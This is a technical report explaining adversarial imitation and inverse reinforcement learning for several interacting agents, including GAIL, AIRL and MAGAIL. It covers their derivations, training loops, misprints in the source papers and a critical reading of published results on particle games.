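# Adversarial imitation methods for learning the rewards of several interacting agents

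## Background: inferring what several agents want from recordings of their behaviour

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of how several interacting agents behaved to infer what they want. Multi-agent imitation learning aims only to reproduce their behaviour. For both problems, adversarial methods train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the recorded behaviour from a learner's, and use the classifier's output as the learner's reward. Researchers developed the idea for a single agent in 2016 and 2017 and extended it to several agents in 2018 and 2019.

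In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested their method on tasks including a small game called Keep-Away. One agent, here called the runner, tries to reach one of two landmarks, and an adversary, here called the blocker, tries to stop it. The blocker does not observe which landmark is the target and has to guess from the runner's movements. Suppose someone has recorded a few hundred rounds and kept only the positions and actions, with no scores and no record of each agent's goal.

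Such recordings could be used to learn a pair of policies, which are rules for choosing actions that play the way the recorded agents played, or a pair of reward functions that explain why they played that way. Policies are enough for somebody who needs realistic players in a simulator of the same game. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) lists further uses for rewards, namely debugging the imitation, inferring the agents' intentions, and training afresh in a new environment. For example, if someone puts a wall in front of the landmark, a copied policy may well run into the wall, while a correct reward function still rewards reaching the landmark, so new training can find the way round.

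The designers of a simulated game write down its rewards, which can differ from what a spectator would guess. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Push* is a game of the same kind with a single landmark. The runner's reward is $-d_{\text{run}}$, where $d_{\text{run}}$ is its distance from the landmark. The blocker's reward is $d_{\text{run}} - d_{\text{block}}$, where $d_{\text{block}}$ is its own distance from the landmark. The two rewards sum to $-d_{\text{block}}$, so the game is not purely competitive. A spectator who assumed that one side's loss is the other's gain would miss that the blocker also gains by standing near the landmark.

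Researchers call the recorded agents "experts" and the recordings "demonstrations", regardless of the agents' skill. They usually also assume, as Song and colleagues state explicitly, that the learner can run the environment as a black box any number of times but cannot get more data from the experts.

### Markov games, best responses and equilibria

The standard model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a second agent can only be part of the environment in this model, with fixed behaviour. He proposed the Markov game as the framework for several agents that all adapt.

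A Markov game for $N$ agents has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a distribution over starting states. Its transition rule, or dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives the probability of the next state given the current state and every agent's action. Each agent $i$ also has a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. In the discrete version of Simple Push, each of the two agents has five actions, so every step has 25 possible joint actions. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. If the agents draw their actions independently given the state, the joint policy is the product of their individual policies and is called a product policy.

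Each agent cares about its discounted return,

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the expected value of this return when agent $i$ plays $\pi_i$ and all the others play $\pi_{-i}$.

The second argument of $J_i$ is what separates games from the single-agent problem. What is the runner's best route? If the blocker sits on the straight line to the target, the best route is a detour; if the blocker has guessed wrong and guards the other landmark, the detour is a waste of time. The question has no answer until somebody says how the blocker plays. Once the others' policies are fixed, they dissolve into the dynamics that agent $i$ faces:

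$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When its reward is averaged over the others' actions in the same way, agent $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and "optimal" is well defined again. An optimal policy in this process is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent plays a best response to all the rest, that is, if $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge J_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\hat\pi_i$.

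Equilibrium is a weaker condition than optimality, because a game may have many equilibria. Two people who walk towards each other in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right, and each convention is a Nash equilibrium. A learner could therefore recover both people's rewards exactly, solve the game, and still choose the convention that the recorded people did not use. Song and colleagues give this as one reason why the single-agent method of recovering the reward and then training on it does not work directly for several agents. The other reason they give is that each agent's problem changes while the others are learning.

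Equilibrium play can also be random. In the two-player game on which Littman demonstrated his algorithm, the optimal policy is probabilistic. So if a recording shows a player acting differently from the same position, the player may have made a mistake or may be randomizing so that the opponent can't predict its moves.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It ignores rewards and equilibria and treats imitation as supervised learning, using every recorded state-action pair to fit a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability in the recorded states. It needs no simulator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as one of three foundational methods.

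The known weakness of behavioural cloning is compounding error. A small mistake takes a cloned policy to a state slightly off the recorded paths, where it has less data to guide it and makes a larger mistake. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured this effect on simulated control tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Cloning never scored above 0.6 on a humanoid task with any amount of data they tried. On Reacher, an easier task, it needed fewer demonstrations than their own method. With several agents, a partner's mistakes can also lead an agent into unfamiliar states. Practitioners mostly use cloning as a warm start. Song and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both pretrain their policies this way before adversarial training.

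### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrated behaviour and looks for a reward under which it is optimal. This definition allows far too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the experts'. Trajectories that the experts never took can also have almost any reward, as long as it is lower than what the experts earned.

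A subtler family of solutions comes from potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, a "potential", and change the reward to

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the added terms are summed along a trajectory with discounting, they cancel in pairs, and over an infinite trajectory with a bounded potential only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, if $\Phi$ is minus the runner's distance from its landmark, the added terms act roughly as a bonus for each step of progress. A runner rewarded only for arriving and a runner that also receives the progress bonus have the same best policy, and no number of recordings from this one environment could tell them apart. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that these are the only changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policy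 whatever the dynamics, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) takes this theorem as its starting point. Games add other ambiguities, because each agent's behaviour also reflects what the others do.

Ambiguity runs in the opposite direction too, since one reward may have many optimal policies. The maximum entropy approach, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, settles this part. It assumes that the expert is as random as it can be while still earning its reward, so that better trajectories are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

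$$p_r(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z_r}\;\eta(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\eta$ is the distribution of starting states, and $Z_r$ is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the dynamics are deterministic and two possible trajectories begin in the same state, one that earns 1 more in total reward is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and one that earns 3 more is about 20 times as likely. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, unlike a rule that experts always choose the best action.

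We can now fit the reward $r$ by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each step along the gradient of the log-likelihood raises the reward on the experts' trajectories and lowers it on the trajectories that the current model predicts. The gradient is zero when these two effects cancel.

The prediction takes a lot of computation because $Z_r$ sums over every trajectory the environment permits. With five actions per step and episodes of 50 steps, the length that Song and colleagues use, one agent has about $9 \times 10^{34}$ possible action sequences and two agents have about $8 \times 10^{69}$. Older algorithms avoided this sum by solving a complete reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment of the reward, which is practical only for small problems. The formula above also describes only one agent. Extending it to several requires a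 model of how imperfectly rational players respond to one another, which Yu and colleagues set out to provide.

### GAIL: matching behaviour with a classifier

Ho and Ermon asked whether a learner that only needs to act has to recover a reward at all. Their answer goes through the occupancy measure of a policy, the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

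The occupancy measure is useful because each valid one belongs to exactly one policy, and because it determines the policy's expected return under any given reward. That return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, so a learner with the expert's occupancy measure earns what the expert earns under any reward, known or unknown. Ho and Ermon proved that recovering a reward by maximum entropy and then training on it amounts to matching occupancy measures. The two problems are duals, and the reward at each state-action pair is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that the two occupancy measures agree there.

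Exact matching would be a mistake with real data. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most pairs of state and action unvisited, and a learner that matched it exactly could never enter them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore measures the mismatch with a classifier, an idea from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a network that separates its pictures from real ones. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $q$ for the learned one. The objective is

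$$\min_q \max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(q),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's output, $H(q)$ is the entropy of the learned policy and $\lambda$ sets how much randomness counts. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal (up to a constant) the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on the multi-agent case, gives GAIL in this same form. The entropy term matters less than its place in the formula suggests: Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on eight of their nine tasks.

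Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and collect its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, which raises $D$ on demonstrated pairs and lowers it on the learner's pairs.
3. Take a reinforcement learning step on the policy with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as the reward.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update so that a noisy gradient does little harm. On their harder physics tasks, the learned policy almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance, and for the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size. The method needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment, about as many as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

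The convention for $D$ varies between papers, which makes it easy to introduce a sign error when comparing them or copying code. In this report, $D$ is always the estimated probability that a sample came from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, in which a high $D$ indicates the learner. Song and colleagues use both conventions, with $D$ high on expert data in their summary of GAIL and high on the learner's data in the objective of their own algorithm. The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but a reward with the wrong sign trains the policy to avoid whatever the experts did.

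GAIL has a limit that its success makes visible. For a given learner, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho_q(s,a)}.$$

A state-action pair that occurs three times as often in the demonstrations as in the learner's data gets $D = 0.75$, which gives the policy a signal to learn from. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so the reward is the same for every action in every state. A new policy trained on that reward would learn nothing. Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward, which leaves the policy as the only output of GAIL that is useful after training.

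### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside

Fu and colleagues keep the adversarial cycle and change the form of the discriminator. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL),

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + q(a \mid s)}.$$

Only $f$ is learned here. The other ingredient, $q(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the program already knows and simply inserts. The policy then trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, and substituting the formula for $D$ turns this into

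$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log q(a \mid s).$$

The term $-\log q$ averages out to the policy's entropy. The policy is thus solving a maximum entropy problem with $f$ as its reward, and as it improves, its own trajectories become a usable sample of the ones that $Z_r$ sums over. That is how AIRL gets round the partition function. (In their background section Fu and colleagues print the policy's reward with the sign reversed; their algorithm and their appendix have it as above.)

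At the optimum $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but this time the discriminator still contains information, in $f$. $D = 0.5$ requires $\exp f = q$, and $q$ is by then the expert's policy, so $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. An action the expert takes 80 per cent of the time gets $f \approx -0.22$, and one it takes 5 per cent of the time gets $f \approx -3.0$.

As a reward, though, $\log \pi_E$ is a disappointment. It favours whatever the expert did in each state, and it is bound up with the environment in which the expert did it. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ in two:

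$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have exactly the form of potential shaping, so $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave $g$ as the reward itself. The split alone does not guarantee this, because $g = \log \pi_E$ with $h = 0$ fits the data just as well. In a test with small random environments, an action-dependent $g$ did end up as a shaped reward of this kind. A $g$ that depends only on the state recovered the true reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this last result for true rewards that are also functions of the state alone. The result also requires certain conditions on the dynamics.

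The extra structure does little harm to imitation quality. With 50 demonstrations on a task with a four-legged "ant", AIRL with an action-dependent $g$ scored 1,239, GAIL scored 1,359 and the experts scored 1,538. On the Half-Cheetah task, AIRL scored 1,840, GAIL 1,643 and the experts 1,811. Fu and colleagues call the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible. An earlier design, which classified whole trajectories instead of single steps, overfitted and failed on all but the simplest task.

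### What a user has to check

When training one of these methods on a game, it is hard to tell whether it has converged. No single loss is expected to fall, because the discriminator and the policy push the same objective in opposite directions. A discriminator output near 0.5 can mean that the policy imitates well, or that the discriminator is too small or undertrained. Games add to the difficulty because the dynamics the runner faces change whenever the blocker's policy does. The theoretical guarantees are also weaker. Ho and Ermon's proof relies on convexity, but the set of Nash equilibria is not always convex, and Song and colleagues have to assume that the equilibrium is unique.

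Even after training converges, the learned reward may be a shaped or otherwise altered version of the agent's own, because such a reward can still lead to behaviour that matches the recordings perfectly. Researchers who work in simulators can compare the learned reward with the true one, which they wrote themselves. Recordings of drivers or footballers come with no true reward to compare against, and good imitation is only weak evidence that the learned reward is correct.

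The next test is transfer, in which researchers freeze the learned reward, change the situation and train new policies on that reward to see whether they behave sensibly. Fu and colleagues did this with a maze in which the opening moved from one side of a wall to the other. Copied policies and action-dependent rewards sent the agent down its old path, which was now blocked, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a game, the situation can change even if the maze stays the same, because a new blocker alters $P_i$ for the runner just as a new wall would. A reward that works only against the recorded blocker has therefore failed to transfer.

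## Imitating several agents with one discriminator each

Song and colleagues' method, multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MAGAIL), trains all the policies at once in a shared simulation, usually with a separate discriminator for each agent. They compared it with a more obvious extension of GAIL, which trains the runner and the blocker separately. This baseline uses GAIL to train a runner against a blocker cloned from the recordings, does the same with the roles swapped, and then puts the two GAIL-trained policies together. Its weakness is that each policy trains only against a clone and is then paired with a policy it has never trained with.

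The derivation of MAGAIL starts from the definition of a Nash equilibrium and relies on several assumptions that matter for interpreting the output.

### From equilibrium to a sum of reward differences

Suppose for now that the rewards $r_i$ are known. Finding a Nash equilibrium is then a constrained optimisation problem. Give each agent a number $v_i(s)$ for every state, as a candidate for what the state is worth to it, and write

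$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[r_i(s,\mathbf a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,v_i(s')\Big]$$

for what agent $i$ gets if it takes action $a_i$ now and collects $v_i$ afterwards. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,v}\;\sum_i\sum_s\Big(v_i(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i}[Q_i(s,a_i)]\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s)\ge Q_i(s,a_i)\;\text{ for all } i, s, a_i.$$

The constraints require that no single action yields more than the candidate value. The objective sums the amounts by which the policies fall short of that value. This sum cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

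In the corridor example, suppose each person earns 1 for passing and 0 for a collision. If both keep left, candidate values of 1 satisfy every constraint and the objective is zero. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide and each earns 0, but either could earn 1 by changing sides alone. The constraints then force both candidate values up to 1, so the objective is 2.

When $v_i$ equals the value $V_i^\pi$ that agent $i$ gets under $\pi$, the objective is zero for every joint policy, because the value of a state is the average of $Q_i$ over the agent's own actions. Only the constraints then distinguish an equilibrium from other joint policies. Song and colleagues extend these constraints from one step to many. Let $\tau_i$ be a sequence of states and of agent $i$'s actions up to time $t$. Let $Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i)$ be the agent's expected return if it follows $\tau_i$ and then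 goes back to $\pi_i$, while the others play $\pi_{-i}$ throughout. The new constraints are $V_i^\pi(s_0) \ge Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i)$ for every agent and every sequence.

These constraints are too strict for games with random transitions if they are taken literally. Even in equilibrium, a runner whose steps sometimes fail does better than its average when they succeed. The next step removes this problem by averaging over the states.

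That step is to form the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective and gives each one a non-negative weight, its multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_i\sum_{\tau_i}\lambda(\tau_i)\Big(Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i) - V_i^\pi(s_0)\Big).$$

Song and colleagues do not look for the best multipliers. They choose $\lambda(\tau_i)$ to be the probability that $\tau_i$ occurs when agent $i$ plays some other policy $q_i$ and everybody else keeps to $\pi_{-i}$. As $t$ grows, the Lagrangian then tends to

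$$\sum_i\Big[J_i(q_i,\pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big].$$

Each bracket is what agent $i$ gains if it alone switches from $\pi_i$ to $q_i$, and in equilibrium no bracket is positive. In the corridor, where both people keep left, someone who switches to keeping right 30 per cent of the time loses 0.3.

Inverse reinforcement learning turns the problem around. The policies are now the experts' and the rewards are unknown, so the learner looks for rewards under which switching costs each expert as much as possible:

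$$\max_{r}\;-\psi(r) + \sum_i\Big(J_i(\pi_E) - \max_{q_i}\big[J_i(q_i,\pi_{E,-i}) + \beta H_i(q_i)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\psi$ is a regulariser (a penalty that rules out implausible rewards), $H_i$ is the entropy of agent $i$'s policy, and $\beta$ is the weight on that entropy. With one agent and $\beta = 1$, this is the regularised maximum entropy problem from which Ho and Ermon derived GAIL. With several agents and a separate penalty $\psi_i$ on each reward, it splits into single-agent problems that each treat the other experts as part of the environment. The connection to Nash equilibrium is looser than it appears from the algebra, because Song and colleagues fix the multipliers by hand and so obtain only a relaxation of the equilibrium problem. This relaxation motivates the objective but does not prove that it is the right one.

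### Where the assumptions enter

Suppose someone recovers rewards this way and then solves the game under them. According to Theorem 6 of the preprint (Theorem 3 in the version that Song and colleagues published), the result is the set of policies that minimises

$$\sum_i -\beta H_i(q_i) + \psi_i^*\big(\rho_{q_i,\pi_{E,-i}} - \rho_{\pi_E}\big),$$

where $\psi_i^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi_i$, measures how far apart two occupancy measures are. Each agent should therefore behave so that, if it took its expert's place among the other experts, nobody could tell the difference.

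The theorem assumes that the game has a single maximum-entropy equilibrium under every reward that the procedure might recover. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, call this a strong assumption, and the corridor shows why. Besides the two conventions, the corridor game has a third equilibrium, in which each person tosses a coin to choose a side. This equilibrium has the highest entropy, so a solver that chooses the equilibrium with the highest entropy would return policies that make the two people collide half the time, even if the recorded pair never collided.

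In practice, MAGAIL trains the agents against its discriminators instead of solving a game from a finished reward. The discriminators directly reward the recorded side of the corridor, so the agents have a reason to choose that side. Multiple equilibria may still disturb the training. One reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper objected that self-interested agents that learn separately may jump between equilibria, and that the paper does not make clear how the method handles this.

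A harder problem is that the theorem compares each learner with its expert when all the other agents are experts. Collecting that data requires running the experts alongside the learner. Viano and colleagues distinguish an interactive setting, where the learner can query the experts for their actions in any state it reaches, from a non-interactive one, where it has only recordings of them. MAGAIL works in the non-interactive setting, so Song and colleagues use the learned policies as partners instead and compare $\rho_q$, the occupancy measure of all the learned policies together, with $\rho_{\pi_E}$.

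Their Proposition 7 justifies the substitution under two conditions. The entropy weight $\beta$ must be zero, because the entropy of agent $i$'s policy depends on which states the agent visits, which in turn depends on whether its partners are experts or learners. The regulariser must also be the one Ho and Ermon designed for GAIL. Both forms of the problem then have the same solution, the experts' policies.

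The two forms agree at the solution but can differ before training reaches it. Suppose the learned runner already plays exactly like its expert, but the learned blocker is still clumsy, so the runner stands on the landmark three times as often as in the recordings. The runner's best discriminator then outputs 0.25 for these states, and the runner's reward there falls below what it gets in states it visits with the right frequency. Training therefore pushes the runner away from its goal to compensate for the blocker's mistakes. If the same runner were paired with an expert blocker, the discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere and the runner would have no reason to change.

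### The objective and the training loop

The regulariser is what turns rewards into classifiers. In terms of a positive reward it is

$$\psi_i(r_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[r_i - \log(1 - e^{-r_i})\big].$$

Write the reward as $r_i = -\log(1 - D_i)$, with $D_i$ between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes the average of $-\log(1-D_i) - \log D_i$ over the experts' data. Subtract it from the difference between the experts' and the learners' rewards, and the terms in $\log(1-D_i)$ on the experts' data cancel. What remains, summed over the agents, is the MAGAIL objective:

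$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_N}\;\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D_i(s,a_i)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1 - D_i(s,a_i))]\Big).$$

Each $D_i$ is a classifier that distinguishes agent $i$'s recorded behaviour from its learned behaviour. Its input includes agent $i$'s action but not the other agents' actions. The discriminators have separate weights, but they influence one another through the simulation, because each agent's policy affects which states the others reach.

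Training starts from cloned policies and then repeats this loop:

1. Run all the current policies together in the simulator and collect a batch of states and joint actions. On the small test games Song and colleagues used batches of 1,000, which is enough for 20 episodes of 50 steps.
2. Draw a batch of the same size from the demonstrations.
3. For each agent, take a gradient step on $D_i$ that raises it on the recorded pairs and lowers it on the learner's pairs.
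4. For each agent, compute the rewards $-\log(1-D_i)$ on the learner's batch. Use them to estimate how much better each action turned out than expected, a quantity called the advantage.
5. For each agent, fit the value estimate to the new returns, and then change the policy by a small step that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Some descriptions use a different reward, such as $\log D_i$ in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020). Both $\log D_i$ and $-\log(1-D_i)$ increase with $D_i$, but the first is always negative and the second is always positive. In a game that can end early, an agent may learn to finish quickly with the first or to stall with the second, merely because of the sign. This cannot happen when episodes have a fixed length.

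### Centralised, decentralised and zero-sum discriminators

The decentralised form of MAGAIL uses one discriminator per agent. Song and colleagues also describe two forms that build in knowledge about how the agents' rewards are related. Formally, they set the regulariser to infinity for rewards that contradict this knowledge.

The centralised form assumes that all agents have the same reward. A single discriminator takes all agents' observations and actions as input, and every agent trains on its output. This is close to ordinary GAIL with the team treated as one agent. It suits teams with a common score, such as three robots that have to cover three landmarks between them, and it can pick up patterns that depend on several agents' actions at once. However, when the joint behaviour looks wrong, the shared reward doesn't show which agent caused it. Even when the agents' interests conflict,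 as with the runner and the blocker, training on one shared discriminator can still lead them to imitate their experts, because only the experts' joint policy matches the recordings exactly. The reward they train on then has nothing to do with their real interests.

The decentralised form assumes nothing about how the rewards are related. Each $D_i$ takes only agent $i$'s observation and action as input. In Keep-Away, for example, the blocker cannot observe the target, so its discriminator has no access to the target either. This form is the sensible default when the agents' interests are mixed or unknown. However, agent $i$'s reward can depend directly on what another agent is doing at the same moment only if this shows up in agent $i$'s observation.

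The zero-sum form is for two agents whose rewards are exactly opposed. If the experts play an equilibrium, agent 1's expected return cannot fall when only agent 2 changes its policy, and cannot rise when only agent 1 changes its policy. The method uses this property to train one network that estimates agent 1's return. Training raises the estimate where the expert for agent 1 plays a learned agent 2, and lowers it where a learned agent 1 plays the expert for agent 2. Since nobody can run the experts, Song and colleagues pair recorded trajectories of one side with learned trajectories of the other. The recorded agent was reacting to a different opponent, whereas the equilibrium property concerns policies that actually play each other. The zero-sum regulariser also does not split into one part per agent, so Theorem 6 and Proposition 7 do not cover it.

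The zero-sum form is reasonable only if one side's gain is the other's loss. In the pushing game described earlier, the blocker is also rewarded for standing near the landmark, so the decentralised form would be safer.

### The policy optimiser and its centralised critic

Steps 4 and 5 of the loop need a reinforcement learning algorithm for several agents. Song and colleagues wrote their own and named it MACK, for multi-agent actor-critic with Kronecker factors. An actor-critic method trains two networks for each agent, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. MACK's estimate of the advantage is

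$$A_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_i(s_{t+j},\mathbf a_{t+j}) + \gamma^k V_i(s_{t+k},a_{-i,t+k}) - V_i(s_t,a_{-i,t}).$$

The first two terms estimate the agent's return by adding the rewards from $k$ steps to the critic's estimate of the remaining return. The last term subtracts the critic's estimate of the return before those steps.

The critic's input includes $a_{-i}$, the actions of all the other agents. Suppose the runner steps towards its target while the blocker heads for the wrong landmark. The runner will do well, but mostly because of the blocker's error. If the critic's input were only the state, the runner's step would get credit for the whole success, and in the next episode, when the blocker guesses right, the same step would get the blame for a failure. Including the blocker's action lets the critic predict the success, which removes most of this noise. The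 extra input does not bias the policy's gradient, because the agents choose their actions independently given the state. After training, the critics are no longer needed, and each policy acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

The Kronecker factors make the policy's steps more efficient. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how much the network's weights change, but a small change in the weights can change the behaviour a lot. A natural gradient step instead measures how much the action probabilities change. This requires a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, which would have about 268 million entries for a single layer connecting 128 units to 128 others, the size Song and colleagues used. The Kronecker approximation replaces it with two 128 by 128 matrices. MACK lowers the learning rate linearly instead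 of using the trust region that Ho and Ermon relied on, and Song and colleagues report that this works about as well.

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient was already an established alternative to MACK. Unlike that method, MACK does not need to know or infer the other agents' policies, and it handles discrete actions without a special gradient estimator. Whether MACK trains better is an open question. Another reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper pointed out that it never compares the two methods, so its results cannot separate the effect of the discriminators from that of the new optimiser. The reviewer asked for a run of the different discriminators with GAIL's original optimiser, but the published paper does not include one.

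The paper contains misprints that matter when implementing the method. The condition on the regulariser has the wrong sign, so it requires the logarithm of a negative number. The policy gradient in the algorithm box is missing the logarithm before the policy. The preprint also omits the minus sign before the last term of the advantage. The published version restores the sign, but its brackets still count the critic's forecast $k$ times. The code that Song and colleagues released under the MIT licence is a useful check, though its last recorded change was in December 2018.

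### Results on the particle tasks

Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL mainly on four small games in which agents move as particles on a plane. In Cooperative Communication, a speaker that cannot move must tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to approach. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks. Keep-Away is the game of the runner and the blocker, and in Predator-Prey three slower predators chase a faster prey among obstacles. Song and colleagues also tested transfer with walkers that carry a plank over changed ground.

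The experts were programs that followed a formula in the cooperative games and were trained with MACK on the true rewards in the competitive ones. The demonstrations were 100 to 400 episodes of 50 steps, each with new starting positions. Song and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and compared MAGAIL with behaviour cloning and with the separate GAIL runs described at the start of this section.

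MAGAIL clearly outperformed cloning in the cooperative games. With 200 demonstrations of Cooperative Navigation, the average reward was −23.1 for centralised MAGAIL, −25.6 for decentralised MAGAIL, −39.2 for separate GAIL runs and −43.1 for cloning. The experts scored −13.5 and random policies −128.1. The gap between decentralised MAGAIL and separate GAIL is the paper's best evidence that training the agents together helps, though it narrows with more data, to −15.6 against −18.8 at 400 demonstrations. In Cooperative Communication, centralised MAGAIL reached −7.1 with 200 demonstrations, close to the experts' −6.2. Cloning scored −10.0 even with 400, which Song and colleagues describe as not coming close to MAGAIL. That is true of the raw scores, but on a scale from random play at 0 to expert play at 1, cloning scores 0.93 and MAGAIL 0.98.

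Competitive games are harder to score because a high reward for the runner can mean a good runner or a bad blocker. Song and colleagues therefore tested each method's policy for one side against a cloned policy for the other. All methods learned from 100 demonstrations. The table gives the average reward of the runner or prey, so higher is better when the tested policy controls the runner or prey, and lower is better when it controls the blocker or predators.

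| Method for the side under test | Runner | Blocker | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24.22 | 24.22 | −93.20 | −93.20 |
| Separate GAIL runs | 26.22 | 24.04 | −90.55 | −93.71 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | 26.61 | 23.28 | −91.36 | −93.75 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | 28.73 | 23.56 | −85.00 | −95.22 |
| Zero-sum MAGAIL | 27.80 | 23.19 | −89.40 | −95.48 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the decentralised and zero-sum forms often do better than the centralised form and cloning, and that the choice of discriminator is therefore important. The ranking of the methods fits this conclusion, but the differences are small compared with the noise. The runner's reward has a standard deviation of about 20 across episodes, and each average comes from 100 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error is about 2 points for each average and almost 3 for the difference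 between two averages. The decentralised runner leads the cloned runner by 4.5 points, about 1.6 standard errors, and the zero-sum runner by less than one point. The largest improvement for a blocker is about one point. In Predator-Prey, the decentralised prey's lead of 8.2 points is roughly as large as its standard error. The paper does not report variation between seeds, which would add to these uncertainties.

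Even with more episodes, this kind of cross-play could show only which policy does best against one particular clone, not how well any policy imitates the experts. The table has no row for the experts, so it gives no measure of how far each policy is from the play it is supposed to copy. A runner that has learned to exploit the clone's habits might score higher than the expert while playing quite differently. The table also does not pair the jointly trained runner and blocker with each other, and the scores do not indicate how either side would fare against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Viano and colleagues make a related point about the evaluation as a whole, which tests whether policies earn high rewards but does not measure the Nash gap, the most that any one agent could gain by deviating alone.

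### Why the discriminators leave no reward behind

Song and colleagues' algorithm outputs the learned policies and the discriminators, which they label reward functions. However, the discriminators work as reward functions only during training. When the learned agents match the experts, every $D_i$ is 0.5 on all the pairs that occur, as in GAIL, and the reward $-\log(1-D_i)$ is 0.69 for each pair. A 50-step episode then has a total reward of about 35 before discounting, whether the runner reaches the landmark or stands still in a familiar place. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* rejects MAGAIL's rewards for this reason. In situations that neither the experts nor the learners ever reach, training does not determine $D_i$, so its value is arbitrary.

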